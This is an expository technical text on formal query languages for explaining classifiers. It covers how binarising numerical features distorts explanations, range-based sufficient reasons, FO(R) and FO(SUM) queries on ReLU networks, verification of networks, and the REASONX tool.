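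Arenas and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram, in which all three successes can lead to the same node. The ten tests then take 30 nodes. They call this diagram free, although it can test a feature twice on one path. For example, the tests for "age ≤ 24" and "age ≤ 16" both start with the first bit. Their algorithm for purely existential or universal queries still works, because every path through the diagram corresponds to a path through the original tree, and the tree's tests don't contradict each other.

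### Combinations that no applicant can have

Converting a model to Boolean features can preserve every decision and still change the explanations. For example, a tree might first test "age ≤ 24" and reject everyone older, then test "age ≤ 16" and accept only those who pass. In the threshold code, a 15-year-old has a 1 on both bits. Being at most 16 should be a sufficient reason for the acceptance. But if only the "age ≤ 16" bit is fixed, the possible completions include someone who is at most 16 and over 24. The tree rejects this impossible person, so the only sufficient reason is "at most 16 and at most 24".

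A tree that tests only "age ≤ 16" makes the same decisions as the other tree at every real age, but for this tree the short reason is sufficient. The two trees compute the same function of age but different functions of the bits, so the explanation depends on how someone wrote the tree, a dependence that a black-box language is meant to prevent. Counterfactuals have the same problem. The impossible person is only one change away from the 15-year-old, so a nearest counterfactual can require the 15-year-old to turn 25 while staying under 17.

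The first-1 code has no impossible combinations, but it gives some people several codes. Suppose a tree accepts everyone up to 24. If a 15-year-old has the code 100, the only minimal sufficient reason is that the first bit is 1, which means "at most 16". With the code 101, there is a second minimal reason, that the third bit is 1, which means "at most 24". The same person gets different explanations depending on an arbitrary choice of code. Choi and colleagues examined the reverse code, in which the last 1 marks the interval, and rejected it because of a related problem, that a minimal reason in terms of bits may not translate into a minimal reason in terms of the original feature. The first-1 code would be a poor basis for computing explanations, but this doesn't invalidate the FOIL prototype, which uses the code only for yes/no answers to existential and universal queries.

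### Distances and feature counts

The nearest counterfactual is the one with the fewest changed features, and binarisation alters that count. In the interval code, any move to a different interval flips exactly two bits, so changing an age from 15 to 17 counts the same as changing it from 15 to 30. In the threshold code, the first change flips one bit and the second flips three. The number of flipped bits doesn't track the difference in years in either code, since going from 16 to 17 flips at least one bit in both, while going from 25 to 80 flips none.

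The distance also depends on the query. The threshold 18 exists only because a user mentioned it. Without it, the move from 15 to 30 flips two bits in the threshold code instead of three. Suppose a 15-year-old could reverse a decision either by being 30 or by having both a job and a house. Without the threshold 18, both counterfactuals are two changes away. With it, being 30 is three changes away, so having a job and a house is the only nearest counterfactual, although the model and the applicant are the same.

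Minimum sufficient reasons are also affected, because the relation ≼ in ExplAIner compares partial instances by the number of features they define. For example, if a model accepts everyone over 18 and an applicant is 20, the interval code gives two minimal reasons when only possible ages are considered. One is that the third bit is 1, which means "over 18 and at most 24", and the other is that the first two bits are 0, which means "over 18". The first is the minimum reason because it uses only one bit, even though its upper limit is irrelevant to the decision. The threshold code avoids this problem because it expresses "over 18" in one bit. However, in that code a reason that places age between two thresholds counts as two features, as many as a job and a house together.

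### Repairing the code

Choi and colleagues found a way to get correct explanations from the interval code by writing every statement about age as a list of excluded intervals. For example, "over 18" excludes two intervals and "over 18 and at most 24" excludes three. Removing a bit from a reason therefore always widens the range, so a minimal reason can no longer contain an unnecessary upper limit.

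Choi and colleagues also changed the treatment of impossible combinations of bits. The usual method uses "and" to join the model with the condition that exactly one bit per feature is 1. Impossible combinations then count as rejected, so a reason for acceptance has to rule them out for every numerical feature, even those that don't affect the decision. If age alone determines the decision, the reason must still include a condition on income. They instead use "if the combination is possible, the model accepts", so impossible combinations count as accepted. For a rejected applicant, they do the same with the negated model. They proved that the minimal reasons in this code that only exclude intervals, and leave at least one interval for each feature, correspond exactly to the minimal reasons for the original features.

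This repair doesn't fit neatly into FOIL or ExplAIner, because it treats impossible combinations as accepted in one case and rejected in the other, while these languages have a single fixed model. AllPos and AllNeg could instead range over possible completions only. This is still quick to check on a tree, because the path to each leaf confines every number to an interval, and the check only has to test whether that interval overlaps with what the partial instance allows. ExplAIner's limit on solver calls relies on these two checks being fast, so it should still hold. Distances and feature counts would be as arbitrary as before.

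Yes/no features can also produce impossible inputs, as in the earlier example of applicants who own a house but have no job. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) deals with them by comparing reasons by the possible inputs they cover. "At most 16" and "at most 16 and at most 24" cover the same people, so they count as equivalent, and a minimality condition removes the redundant "at most 24".

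### Reasons that name a range

A more direct solution is to let explanations contain ranges. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use a decision tree that gives a yes/no answer based on age and body mass index (BMI). The tree's thresholds divide age at 18 and 40 and BMI at 25, 27 and 30. As Darwiche spells out for the same example, the answer is "yes" in three cases:

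- the person is under 18 and has a BMI of at least 30;
- the person is at least 18 but under 40 and has a BMI of at least 27;
- the person is 40 or over and has a BMI of at least 25.

The model answers "yes" for someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28. An ordinary sufficient reason can only keep or drop the intervals containing those values, "40 or over" and "BMI from 27 to under 30". Neither interval is enough alone, because the first allows a BMI of 20 and the second allows an age of 10. The only sufficient reason is therefore the whole input, which explains nothing. If reasons may contain wider ranges, there are two: "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27" and "at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25".

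Ji and Darwiche find these *general sufficient reasons* with a variant of the operator that produces complete reasons. For each of the person's values, it keeps the inputs that get a "yes" and would still get one if they had that value. Setting the age to 42 doesn't turn any "yes" into a "no". Setting the BMI to 28 does for the under-18s, so the operator removes them. The two general reasons are the widest combinations of ranges that contain only the remaining inputs. For yes/no features, the two operators give the same result.

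Ranges also improve counterfactual explanations. In the ordinary version, the necessary reason "BMI from 27 to under 30" guarantees only that *some* BMI outside the range would reverse the decision, and a BMI of 32 would not. The general version is "BMI of at least 25", and every BMI below 25 reverses the decision if the age stays the same.

Choi and colleagues had already allowed ranges in minimal reasons, but Ji and Darwiche added a rule that excludes a reason if another one uses only some of its features. In the six-case example, the tree accepts the input x = 3, y = 12. One reason is that x is at least 2 and under 6. Another is that x is under 6 and y is at least −7. Choi and colleagues count both, while Ji and Darwiche keep only the first because it doesn't need y. Their rule keeps unnecessary features out of explanations, but the user no longer learns that the tree would also accept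 x = 1 with y = 12.

One could also read ranges off the path that a person's data follows through the tree. This is easier, but some sufficient reasons don't correspond to any path. Two trees that make identical decisions may also give different explanations, whereas general sufficient reasons depend only on the decisions.

### Widening a reason step by step

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from an ordinary minimal sufficient reason and widens the range of one feature at a time, using a solver to confirm after each step that the decision is still guaranteed. For the person with a BMI of 28, widening age first gives "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27", while widening BMI first gives "at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25". The order therefore determines which of the two general reasons the method finds.

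It also works for models without a fixed list of thresholds. One of their examples computes a student's score as

max(0.3·Q + 0.6·X + 0.1·H, R)

from marks between 0 and 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional research project. A score of at least 7 but under 9 earns a B. A student with the marks 5, 10, 5 and 8, in that order, scores 8. The quiz and project marks are a sufficient reason for the B: the project alone secures a score of 8, and with 5 on the quiz even perfect marks for the exam and homework give only 8.5.

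The algorithm widens the range of quiz marks by raising the mark in steps of 0.2 while letting the other two marks take any value. At 6.6 the highest possible weighted score is 8.98, but at 6.8 it is 9.04, which would earn an A. The quiz mark can also fall to 0, because the project mark guarantees the B. The project mark can vary from 7 to 8.8. The resulting explanation is that any student with a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 gets a B. This is correct but slightly too narrow, since the exact upper limits are 6⅔ and 9. Smaller steps get closer to these limits but need more solver calls, although a binary search can reduce the number.

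Trees and forests don't need a step size, because the algorithm can add whole intervals. Izza and colleagues tested random forests of 100 trees on 38 datasets. Their program uses the encoding from Izza and Marques-Silva's *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021), which collects a feature's thresholds from all the trees and creates one Boolean variable for each interval. Producing an explanation with ranges took 7.11 seconds on average. For a spam dataset with 57 features, the average rose from 0.15 seconds for the ordinary reason to 0.94 seconds with ranges, and the slowest case rose from 0.80 to 144.48 seconds.

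In all but three datasets, the algorithm widened the ranges of some features, often by hundreds of intervals. The reported figures count intervals, not years or dollars, and a forest with 100 trees can have many thresholds close together, so the figures don't show how much wider the ranges would look to a person.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) replaces the step-by-step search with optimisation under the constraint that the prediction changes. For the student, this would find the lowest quiz mark above 5 at which a grade other than B becomes possible, giving the limit of 6⅔ directly.

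No general query language includes any of these explanation types yet. In the ExplAIner paper, Arenas and colleagues defend the restriction to Boolean models as common practice in research on formal explanations. Neither ExplAIner nor OPT-DT-FOIL has yet been extended to numerical features.

### Networks have no fixed thresholds

The exact conversion of trees relies on every test involving a single feature. A neural network adds up weighted features, so the point at which one feature tips the decision depends on the others. Suppose a neuron accepts an applicant if

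income − 2 × debt ≥ 0.

At a debt of 14,975, the neuron rejects an applicant with an income of 29,900 and accepts one with an income of 30,000. For any two different incomes, there is a debt at which the neuron accepts only the higher one. No two incomes can therefore share an interval, and no finite set of thresholds reproduces the neuron's decisions. Binarising only the weights, as in a binarised neural network, wouldn't help, because the rule "income − debt ≥ 0" has the same problem even though its only weights are +1 and −1.

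If incomes are whole dollars within a fixed range, a finite set of intervals exists, but it needs one interval for each possible income. Rounding to the nearest thousand would keep the number manageable, but it would change decisions near the boundary, so a property proved for the rounded model might not hold for the network. Explaining a single decision requires only one range per feature within which the decision stays the same, which is why Izza and colleagues could find ranges for the student's grade even though the score contains a weighted sum.

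## How can a model with real-valued inputs be queried directly?

If a logic's variables range over the real numbers, nobody has to choose thresholds. First-order logic over the reals, FO(R), has symbols for addition, multiplication, the order <, the constants 0 and 1, and a function F for the model. Grohe and colleagues proposed it as a query language for neural networks in a 2024 paper that appeared at the database theory conference ICDT in 2025. FO(R_lin), the restriction of FO(R) to linear arithmetic, allows multiplication only by constants, so it can express y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 7 but not y = 5x₁·x₂ − 3. The neuron from the previous section accepts an applicant if income − 2 × debt ≥ 0. This condition is also linear, so a query can use it unchanged.

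Both logics come from research on *constraint databases* around the year 2000, which dealt mainly with spatial and temporal data. A constraint database stores an infinite set as a formula. For example, it can store a triangular park as x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 ∧ x + y ≤ 1, and a query can test whether a given road crosses the park. The set of inputs that a numerical classifier accepts is also infinite and has a finite description.

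The symbol F takes a fixed number of arguments, so a formula for models with three features doesn't apply to models with four, whereas a FOIL formula works for any number of features.

### A network with one input

The examples below use a small neural network with two hidden neurons:

F(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0.

F(x) is 0 up to x = 1, rises linearly to 2 at x = 3, and stays at 2 after that. Every ReLU network computes a function of this type, continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces.

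A network is *robust* around an input a if small changes to a have little effect on the output:

∀x (d(x,a) < ε → |F(x) − F(a)| < δ).

Here d is a distance, and the user chooses ε and δ. At a = 5 with ε = 2, the formula is true for every positive δ, because F is 2 everywhere between 3 and 7. At a = 2 with ε = 0.5, it is true only if δ is at least 0.5, because the output there changes as fast as the input. For several inputs, the formula stays linear if d is the sum of the differences or the largest of them. Straight-line distance uses squares, so it needs full FO(R).

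Grohe and colleagues define the *contribution* of a feature as the inverse of the smallest change to it that alters the output significantly. For a single input, a change of size r is significant if

change(r) = r > 0 ∧ (|F(a − r) − F(a)| > ε ∨ |F(a + r) − F(a)| > ε),

and r is the smallest such change if change(r) ∧ ∀r′ (change(r′) → r ≤ r′). With more features, the others keep their values.

FO(R) can also express the derivative. The number l is the slope of F at c if

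∀ε>0 ∃δ>0 ∀x (0 < |x − c| < δ → |F(x) − F(c) − l·(x − c)| < ε·|x − c|).

This is the textbook definition of the derivative, multiplied out to avoid division. It contains products of variables, so it isn't linear. The slope is 1 at c = 2 and 0 at c = 5. At c = 1 and c = 3 no l satisfies the formula, because the slope changes there. A user can therefore find the network's breakpoints by asking where no slope exists. In their 2026 paper, Grohe and colleagues mention a query that returns each breakpoint with the slope to its right, which here gives (1,1) and (3,0).

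### Nearest inputs that don't exist

Suppose the model accepts x if F(x) ≥ 1, which means x ≥ 2. The nearest counterfactual x for a rejected input a satisfies

F(x) ≥ 1 ∧ ∀y (F(y) ≥ 1 → d(x,a) ≤ d(y,a)).

For a = 0, the only answer is x = 2. But if acceptance requires F(x) > 1, the accepted inputs are all the numbers above 2, and none of them is nearest to 0, because 2.01 is nearer than 2.1, 2.001 is nearer than 2.01, and so on. The formula is then false for every x.

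Grohe and colleagues' counterfactual formula has a strict inequality of this kind, F(x) > 0.9. Since a ReLU network is continuous, an output above 0.9 stays above 0.9 when the input moves a tiny step towards a. The published formula therefore has no answer for any ReLU network that rejects a. The definition of contribution has the same flaw because it requires a change of more than ε. If > is replaced with ≥, both formulas have an answer whenever a suitable input or change exists.

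For counterfactuals, this repair works in only one direction. A model that accepts at F(x) ≥ 1 rejects at F(x) < 1, so an accepted input such as 5 has no nearest rejected one. Every number below 2 gets rejected, but 2 itself doesn't. One can ask for a distance instead, namely the largest r such that every rejected input is at least r away:

∀y (F(y) < 1 → d(y,a) ≥ r) ∧ ∀s (∀y (F(y) < 1 → d(y,a) ≥ s) → s ≤ r).

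For a = 5, the answer is r = 3. Boolean models never have this problem. They have finitely many inputs, so if any inputs get the opposite decision, at least one of those is nearest.

### Evaluating a query by removing its quantifiers

To evaluate a query, a program first replaces F with a formula that defines it. For the small network, y = F(x) becomes

(x ≤ 1 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (1 < x ∧ x ≤ 3 ∧ y = x − 1) ∨ (x > 3 ∧ y = 2).

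The query is now a statement about real numbers alone, with no symbol for the model. The program then removes the quantifiers one at a time, a process called *quantifier elimination*.

Take the question of whether the model accepts any input within distance r of a:

∃y (F(y) ≥ 1 ∧ a − r ≤ y ∧ y ≤ a + r).

After the substitution, F(y) ≥ 1 simplifies to y ≥ 2. The variable y now has two lower bounds, 2 and a − r, and one upper bound, a + r. A suitable y exists exactly when each lower bound is at most the upper bound, so the formula is equivalent to

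The condition 2 ≤ a + r ∧ a − r ≤ a + r simplifies to r ≥ 2 − a ∧ r ≥ 0.

The result is a single formula that covers every starting point. For a = 0 it gives r ≥ 2, so the smallest distance is 2. If the query used F(y) > 1, the formula would give r > 2, which has no smallest solution. To remove "for all y", the program rewrites it as "there is no y such that not".

Comparing lower and upper bounds in this way is called *Fourier–Motzkin elimination*, and it works for linear formulas. Elimination is also always possible for formulas with products of variables, but it requires more complex methods. For example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0.

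In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) uses a different method for linear formulas. The method represents each real number as an infinite string of digits and translates the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite machine that reads such strings and accepts one if it passes through a final state infinitely often. "And", "or" and "not" each have a corresponding construction on these automata, and testing whether an automaton accepts any string takes time linear in its size.

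### What limits the polynomial bound

For a fixed query, elimination takes polynomial time in the length of the formula that defines F, if that formula has no quantifiers. The time grows doubly exponentially with the number of quantifiers. Each network input needs its own quantified variable, so the robustness query for a 784-pixel image has 784 quantified variables. The polynomial bound is therefore useful only if the number of inputs is fixed and, in practice, small.

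Grohe and colleagues concluded in 2024 that one can, in principle, evaluate FO(R) queries on ReLU networks in polynomial time. But the formula for F can be far longer than the description of the network. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. A network that applies T thirty times in a row has only 60 hidden neurons, but its function has more than a billion linear pieces between 0 and 1. Listing the pieces as cases, as in the formula for the small network, is then hopeless. If the program instead keeps a quantified variable for each neuron, the number of quantifiers grows with the network.

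In a 2026 paper, Grohe and colleagues showed that no encoding avoids this unless P = NP. They proved that deciding whether a network ever outputs anything other than 0, which is the query ∃x F(x) ≠ 0, is NP-complete even if the network has a single input, as long as its depth is unrestricted. Grohe notes that this query is easy if the depth and the number of inputs are both fixed. With one input and n neurons per layer, the first layer creates at most n + 1 pieces, and each later layer splits each piece into at most n + 1. Four hidden layers therefore give at most (n + 1)⁴ pieces, which is polynomial in n.

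Grohe and colleagues call the algorithms "notoriously complex", even where the bound is polynomial. They use FO(R) as a benchmark for how much other languages can express about a model's input-output behaviour, and don't propose it as practical software. FO(R) can't express some properties of that behaviour, such as the function's integral.

### Queries that verification tools already answer

A much smaller fragment has been in practical use for years. Each formula has "for all" quantifiers followed by a linear condition without quantifiers, as in the robustness query. Engineers who verify neural networks write most of their specifications in this form, and Grohe and colleagues describe these specifications as a minimal query language.

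To evaluate a universal query, a tool searches for a counterexample. For the query ∀x F(x) ≤ 2, that is an input x with F(x) > 2. Each ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once the tool fixes which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and the search becomes a *linear program*, a system of linear inequalities that algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

| ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 3) | F(x) | Can F(x) exceed 2? |
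| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off, x ≤ 1 | off, x ≤ 3 | 0 | no |
| on, x ≥ 1 | off, x ≤ 3 | x − 1 | only if x > 3, which contradicts x ≤ 3 |
| on, x ≥ 1 | on, x ≥ 3 | 2 | no |
| off, x ≤ 1 | on, x ≥ 3 | – | no such x |

None of the four cases contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all real inputs. A network with k hidden neurons has up to 2ᵏ cases, so solvers have built-in support for ReLU and try to avoid listing every case.

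Bollig's notes give an example in which trying a few inputs would be misleading. Two networks have the same structure, with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first computes exactly the maximum of its inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and outputs 3.049 for (3,2), 9.026 for (4,9) and 92.79 for (4,93). All three outputs are within 0.3 of the maximum, but the universal query "for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.3 of the maximum" is false because the network outputs 10.853 for (10,0).

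These queries become hard when the number of inputs can grow, even for shallow networks. The *reachability* problem is to decide whether some input meets given linear conditions while its output meets others. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) corrected flaws in the original proof that this problem is NP-complete and identified the number of ReLU neurons as the source of the hardness. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and one output.

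The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) shows how a network can encode a satisfiability problem. Let p and q be real inputs between 0 and 1, and let

F(p,q) = 2 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − q) + (|p − ½| − ½) + (|q − ½| − ½).

When p and q are each 0 or 1, each ReLU term subtracts 1 if its clause is false and nothing if it is true. The last two terms are negative unless p and q are each 0 or 1, which rules out values such as ½. The output therefore reaches 2 only when p and q form a satisfying assignment, here (0,1) or (1,1). Because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), a single hidden layer is enough. Each propositional variable needs its own input, so the number of inputs must grow with the number of variables.

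### REASONX, a query tool for numerical decision trees

Decision trees avoid the problem with depth because each leaf adds one case to the formula, so a tree with 500 leaves produces at most 500 cases. *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) presents REASONX, a tool that queries such trees without making their features discrete. It also accepts tests on weighted sums, so "income − 2 × debt ≥ 0" can be a single node.

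REASONX has a Python layer and a Prolog layer. In Python, the user supplies a tree trained with a standard library, along with any constraints. REASONX translates these into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, extended with CLP(R), or *constraint logic programming* over the reals. According to *Reason to explain* (2023), a companion paper, CLP(R) adds tests for whether linear constraints are satisfiable, follow from one another or are equivalent. It can also project constraints onto fewer variables and solve optimisation problems. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes one Prolog fact, which lists the path's conditions, the predicted class and the tree's confidence in it.

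The 2026 version, *ReasonX*, adds a formal query algebra with a small set of operators. Every operator returns a set of linear constraints, so the answer to one query can be part of the next. The paper's running example is a tree with the single test x₁ + x₂ < 5, which predicts class 0 if the test succeeds and class 1 if it fails. Let F now be an instance with the values (2,2), and let CE be an instance of class 1 with the same x₁. To find the CE nearest to F, the tool proceeds as follows:

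1. The operator *inst* collects the path conditions, F.x₁ + F.x₂ < 5 and CE.x₁ + CE.x₂ ≥ 5.
2. *Cross* joins them with the user's constraints, F.x₁ = 2, F.x₂ = 2 and CE.x₁ = F.x₁.
3. *Sat* discards combinations that have no solution. This one has solutions, so it stays.
4. *Inf* minimises the distance between F and CE, which gives CE.x₂ = 3.
5. *Projection* removes the variables of F and leaves CE.x₁ = 2 and CE.x₂ = 3.

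Without the minimisation, the answer is the whole region CE.x₁ = 2, CE.x₂ ≥ 3. In a larger tree, several leaves may have the opposite class. REASONX returns the nearest point for each one, so the user has to pick the closest.

Suppose the user knows only that F.x₁ = 2. The path condition for F then requires F.x₂ < 3, while CE.x₂ must be at least 3. The distance between them can be arbitrarily small but never 0, so there is no minimum and the query has no answer. The same problem arose with F(x) > 1. REASONX's *relax* operator avoids it by replacing F.x₂ < 3 with F.x₂ ≤ 3 − ε for a small ε. The nearest pair is then F.x₂ = 3 − ε and CE.x₂ = 3. (The paper mistakenly swaps these two values.) The user gets an answer, but the distance it gives is ε, which is a setting of the tool rather than a property of the tree.

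The algebra has no "for all" operator, but an empty answer can serve the same purpose. State and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dialogue about a rejected loan applicant aged 35. REASONX gives two ways to get the loan: pay off a car lease, or be ten years older. The applicant finds the second odd and repeats the query for anyone with the same profile aged 35 or under. REASONX finds no way for such a person to get the loan, which proves that the model rejects them all and leads the applicant to suspect age bias.

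A query can also involve two trees. In the running example, suppose a second tree tests x₁ + x₂ < 6 instead. The values of CE that both trees assign to class 1 are then x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≥ 4. In a test on census data, two trees trained on different halves of the data had slightly different thresholds for the same person. One changed its prediction to a high income at a capital gain above 5,095.5, the other only above 5,119. If the second tree replaced the first, someone who had reached 5,100 to get a high-income prediction would no longer get it.

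REASONX treats yes/no and categorical features as whole-number variables, which makes the optimisation harder. When it minimises a distance, it returns only one assignment of values to these features, even if others are equally good, so the answer is correct but may be incomplete.

On census data, finding nearest counterfactuals for trees of depth 5 took less than 0.3 seconds on average when the distance was the sum of the differences. Such trees have at most 32 leaves, so the timings don't show how fast the tool is on larger trees.

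REASONX can explain a neural network or a large ensemble of trees only through a *surrogate*, a decision tree trained to imitate the original model. In the census test, a surrogate of depth 3 agreed with a boosted-tree model on 92.1% of held-out records. REASONX estimates how often the original model agrees with a counterfactual rule by sampling 10,000 points that satisfy the rule. An answer is provably true of the surrogate but only an estimate for the original model.

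## What can be asked when the language sees a network's weights?

FO(R) treats a network as a function, so a query can't mention its neurons. In a 2026 talk, Grohe gave the example of a network that sets a car's brake force from its speed and its distance to an obstacle. FO(R) can express whether the car always brakes fully at close range, but not how many parameters the network has or which of them have no noticeable effect on the output.

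FO(SUM), or first-order logic with summation, is a white-box query language. Its variables range over the network's neurons, and its formulas can add up weights. Grohe and colleagues took it from Erich Grädel and Yuri Gurevich's 1990s work on logics for structures that include numbers.

### A network as a weighted graph

In FO(SUM), a network is a graph whose nodes are the inputs, the hidden neurons and the outputs. Every edge has a weight, and every node except the inputs has a bias. The network from the previous section, F(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3), has an input node "in", an output node "out" with bias 0, and two hidden neurons, here called p and q:

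| Neuron | Bias | Weight from in | Weight to out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| q | −3 | 1 | −1 |

The language has two kinds of expression. *Formulas* are true or false. They can state that there is an edge from u to v, written E(u,v), that two variables stand for the same neuron, or that one number is smaller than another, and they can use the usual connectives and quantifiers. *Weight terms* have numbers as values. The simplest are constants, the bias b(u) and the weight w(u,v). From these, users build longer terms with the four arithmetic operations, with "if φ then s else t", and with sums. The sum

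Σ_{u:φ} t

adds up t over all neurons u that satisfy the formula φ. A term can also be undefined, for example after a division by zero. The papers write ⊥ for this, which has nothing to do with the undefined features of a partial instance.

Summation can define the other common aggregates. The term Σ_{u:E(in,u)} 1 counts the neurons connected to the input, which gives 2 for F. An average is a sum divided by a count, and a maximum is the average of a value over the neurons where it is largest. SQL has the same operations, and Grohe and colleagues describe FO(SUM) as essentially an abstraction of SQL.

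### Three queries on the small network

FO(SUM) has no symbol for the function F, so a query has to compute it from the weights. Let val be the input value, and let ReLU(z) abbreviate "if z > 0 then z else 0". For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the output is

eval = b(out) + Σ_{u:E(in,u)} w(u,out) · ReLU(b(u) + w(in,u) · val).

At val = 2, neuron p contributes 1 · ReLU(1) = 1 and q contributes −1 · ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is 1. For deeper networks, one defines a term for each layer. If t₁(u) is the value of a neuron in the first hidden layer, then a neuron in the second has the value

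t₂(u) = ReLU(b(u) + Σ_{v:E(v,u)} w(v,u) · t₁(v)),

and so on. The user has to know the number of layers to write the query.

The second query finds neurons that the network doesn't need on a given input. Let eval′(z) be the term eval with the extra condition u ≠ z in the sum, which leaves out neuron z. The formula |eval − eval′(z)| < ε defines the neurons whose removal changes the output by less than ε.

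| Input | Output | Output without p | Output without q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

At x = 2, removing q does not change the output, but at x = 4 the network needs both neurons. The formula tests one neuron at a time, so removing several neurons that each pass the test may still change the output by more than ε. Grohe gives a similar query for single edges.

The third query computes an integral. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, the slope can change only where a hidden neuron switches on or off. For a neuron u this happens at

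x(u) = −b(u) / w(in,u),

which is 1 for p and 3 for q. Substituting these values for val in eval gives the heights y(p) = 0 and y(q) = 2. Between two neighbouring breakpoints the function is a straight line, so the area under it is

½ · (y(p) + y(q)) · (x(q) − x(p)) = ½ · 2 · 2 = 2.

The query adds up these areas over all pairs of neurons with neighbouring breakpoints. However, several neurons can have the same breakpoint. If we replace q with two copies that each have weight −½ to the output, the function stays the same, but the sum now counts the area once for each copy. The published term therefore divides each area by the number of pairs that describe the same piece, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.

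### SHAP scores as queries

SHAP scores, which FOIL can't express, start from the difference between a model's output on one input and its average output, and divide that difference among the features. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep their values from the input and the other features vary at random. In a model with m features, the score of feature i is

SHAP(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (m − 1 − |S|)! / m! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

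where S ranges over all sets of features that don't contain i. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The score is therefore the average effect of fixing feature i when one fixes the features one after another in random order.

Take the model G(x₁,x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the input (1,0). The average output is v(∅) = 1/6. Fixing x₁ = 1 raises the average to 1/2, fixing x₂ = 0 lowers it to 0, and fixing both also gives 0. The scores are

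SHAP(1) = ½ · (1/2 − 1/6) + ½ · (0 − 0) = 1/6,

SHAP(2) = ½ · (0 − 1/6) + ½ · (0 − 1/2) = −1/3.

They add up to −1/6, the difference between the output of 0 and the average of 1/6.

If the features are independent and uniformly distributed over intervals, each v(S) is an integral over the features outside S, divided by the lengths of their intervals. Grohe and colleagues proved that FO(SUM) can express such integrals for any fixed depth and number of inputs. Because the number of inputs is fixed, the sum over S has a fixed number of terms, and the user can write it out in full. For 30 features, each score needs more than 500 million terms, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. The distributional assumption is also strong, because features such as age and income are rarely independent.

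### What FO(R) can't express

Grohe and colleagues compared the two languages on model-agnostic queries, whose answers depend only on the function the network computes. A white-box language can also express such queries. One example is eval, which always gives the same value for two networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function.

For networks with one input and one hidden layer, FO(SUM) can express whether the integral from 0 to 1 of the network's function is zero, but FO(R) can't. The proof takes two finite sets of numbers, S₁ and S₂, with no element in common. It constructs a function that is 0 except for a narrow upward tooth at each number in S₁ and an equal downward tooth at each number in S₂, so its integral is zero exactly when the sets have the same size. FO(R) can define this function from the two sets, so if it could also express that the integral is zero, it could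 express that S₁ and S₂ have the same size, which it can't.

No such formula exists. First-order logic can't compare the sizes of two sets in a finite ordered structure, for much the same reason that FOIL can't compare two large blocks of features. Adding arithmetic on the real numbers doesn't help with questions of this kind, by a known theorem about constraint databases.

FO(R) can't define SHAP scores either. For a model F with a single feature, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the score at y is F(y) minus the integral of F over that interval, so a formula for the score would also give the integral.

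### What FO(SUM) can't express without a known depth

The second result, by contrast, is that any FO(SUM) formula φ that is model-agnostic on networks of every depth is trivial. That is, φ is either true of all networks with the given number of inputs or false of all of them.

To see why, consider any two networks N₁ and N₂ with the same number of inputs. We can build a network A from two long chains of neurons that only pass values along, with N₁ in the middle of the left chain and N₂ in the middle of the right chain. Only the left chain affects the output, so A computes the same function as N₁. Swapping N₁ and N₂ gives a network B that computes the same function as N₂.

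An FO(SUM) formula is *local*. Roughly, its truth depends only on what the graph looks like within a fixed distance of each neuron, and on how often each such neighbourhood occurs. If the chains are long enough, A and B contain the same neighbourhoods equally often, so φ has the same truth value on both. Since φ depends only on the function a network computes, it must also have the same truth value on N₁ and N₂.

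FO(SUM) therefore cannot express even the question "is F(0) = 0?", a one-line formula in FO(R), if the network's depth is unknown. White-box questions, such as those about the size of a layer, are unaffected. Grohe and colleagues compare a network's depth to a database's schema (its list of tables and columns), which a user normally has to know to write an SQL query. The comparison seems fair for an engineer who works with one architecture, but less so for someone searching a large collection of different models.

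### Cutting space into cells

The main theorem of the 2024 paper is that FO(SUM) can express every query in FO(R_lin), the linear part of FO(R), on networks with fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs. This is surprising because FO(R_lin) can quantify over infinitely many real numbers, while FO(SUM) can quantify only over a finite set of neurons.

The proof divides space into finitely many *cells* within which nothing relevant to the query changes. For the query ∃x F(x) > 1.5 on the small network, the pieces of F lie on the lines y = 0, y = x − 1 and y = 2, and the query adds the line y = 1.5. These lines cross at x = 1, x = 2.5 and x = 3. The three points and the four open intervals around them are the cells of the x-axis, and the lines keep the same vertical order above each cell. Between 2.5 and 3, for example, the order from bottom to top is 0, 1.5, x − 1, 2. Since F(x) = x − 1 there,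 F is above 1.5 on the whole cell. F is also above 1.5 at x = 3 and on the interval beyond it, but on no other cell. Therefore ∃x F(x) > 1.5 is true and ∀x F(x) > 1.5 is false.

With more variables, the construction works in more dimensions and stacks the cells of each dimension above those of the previous one. To process "there is a y", it moves from the selected cells to the cells below them. To process "for all y", it does the same with the unselected cells and then takes the complement.

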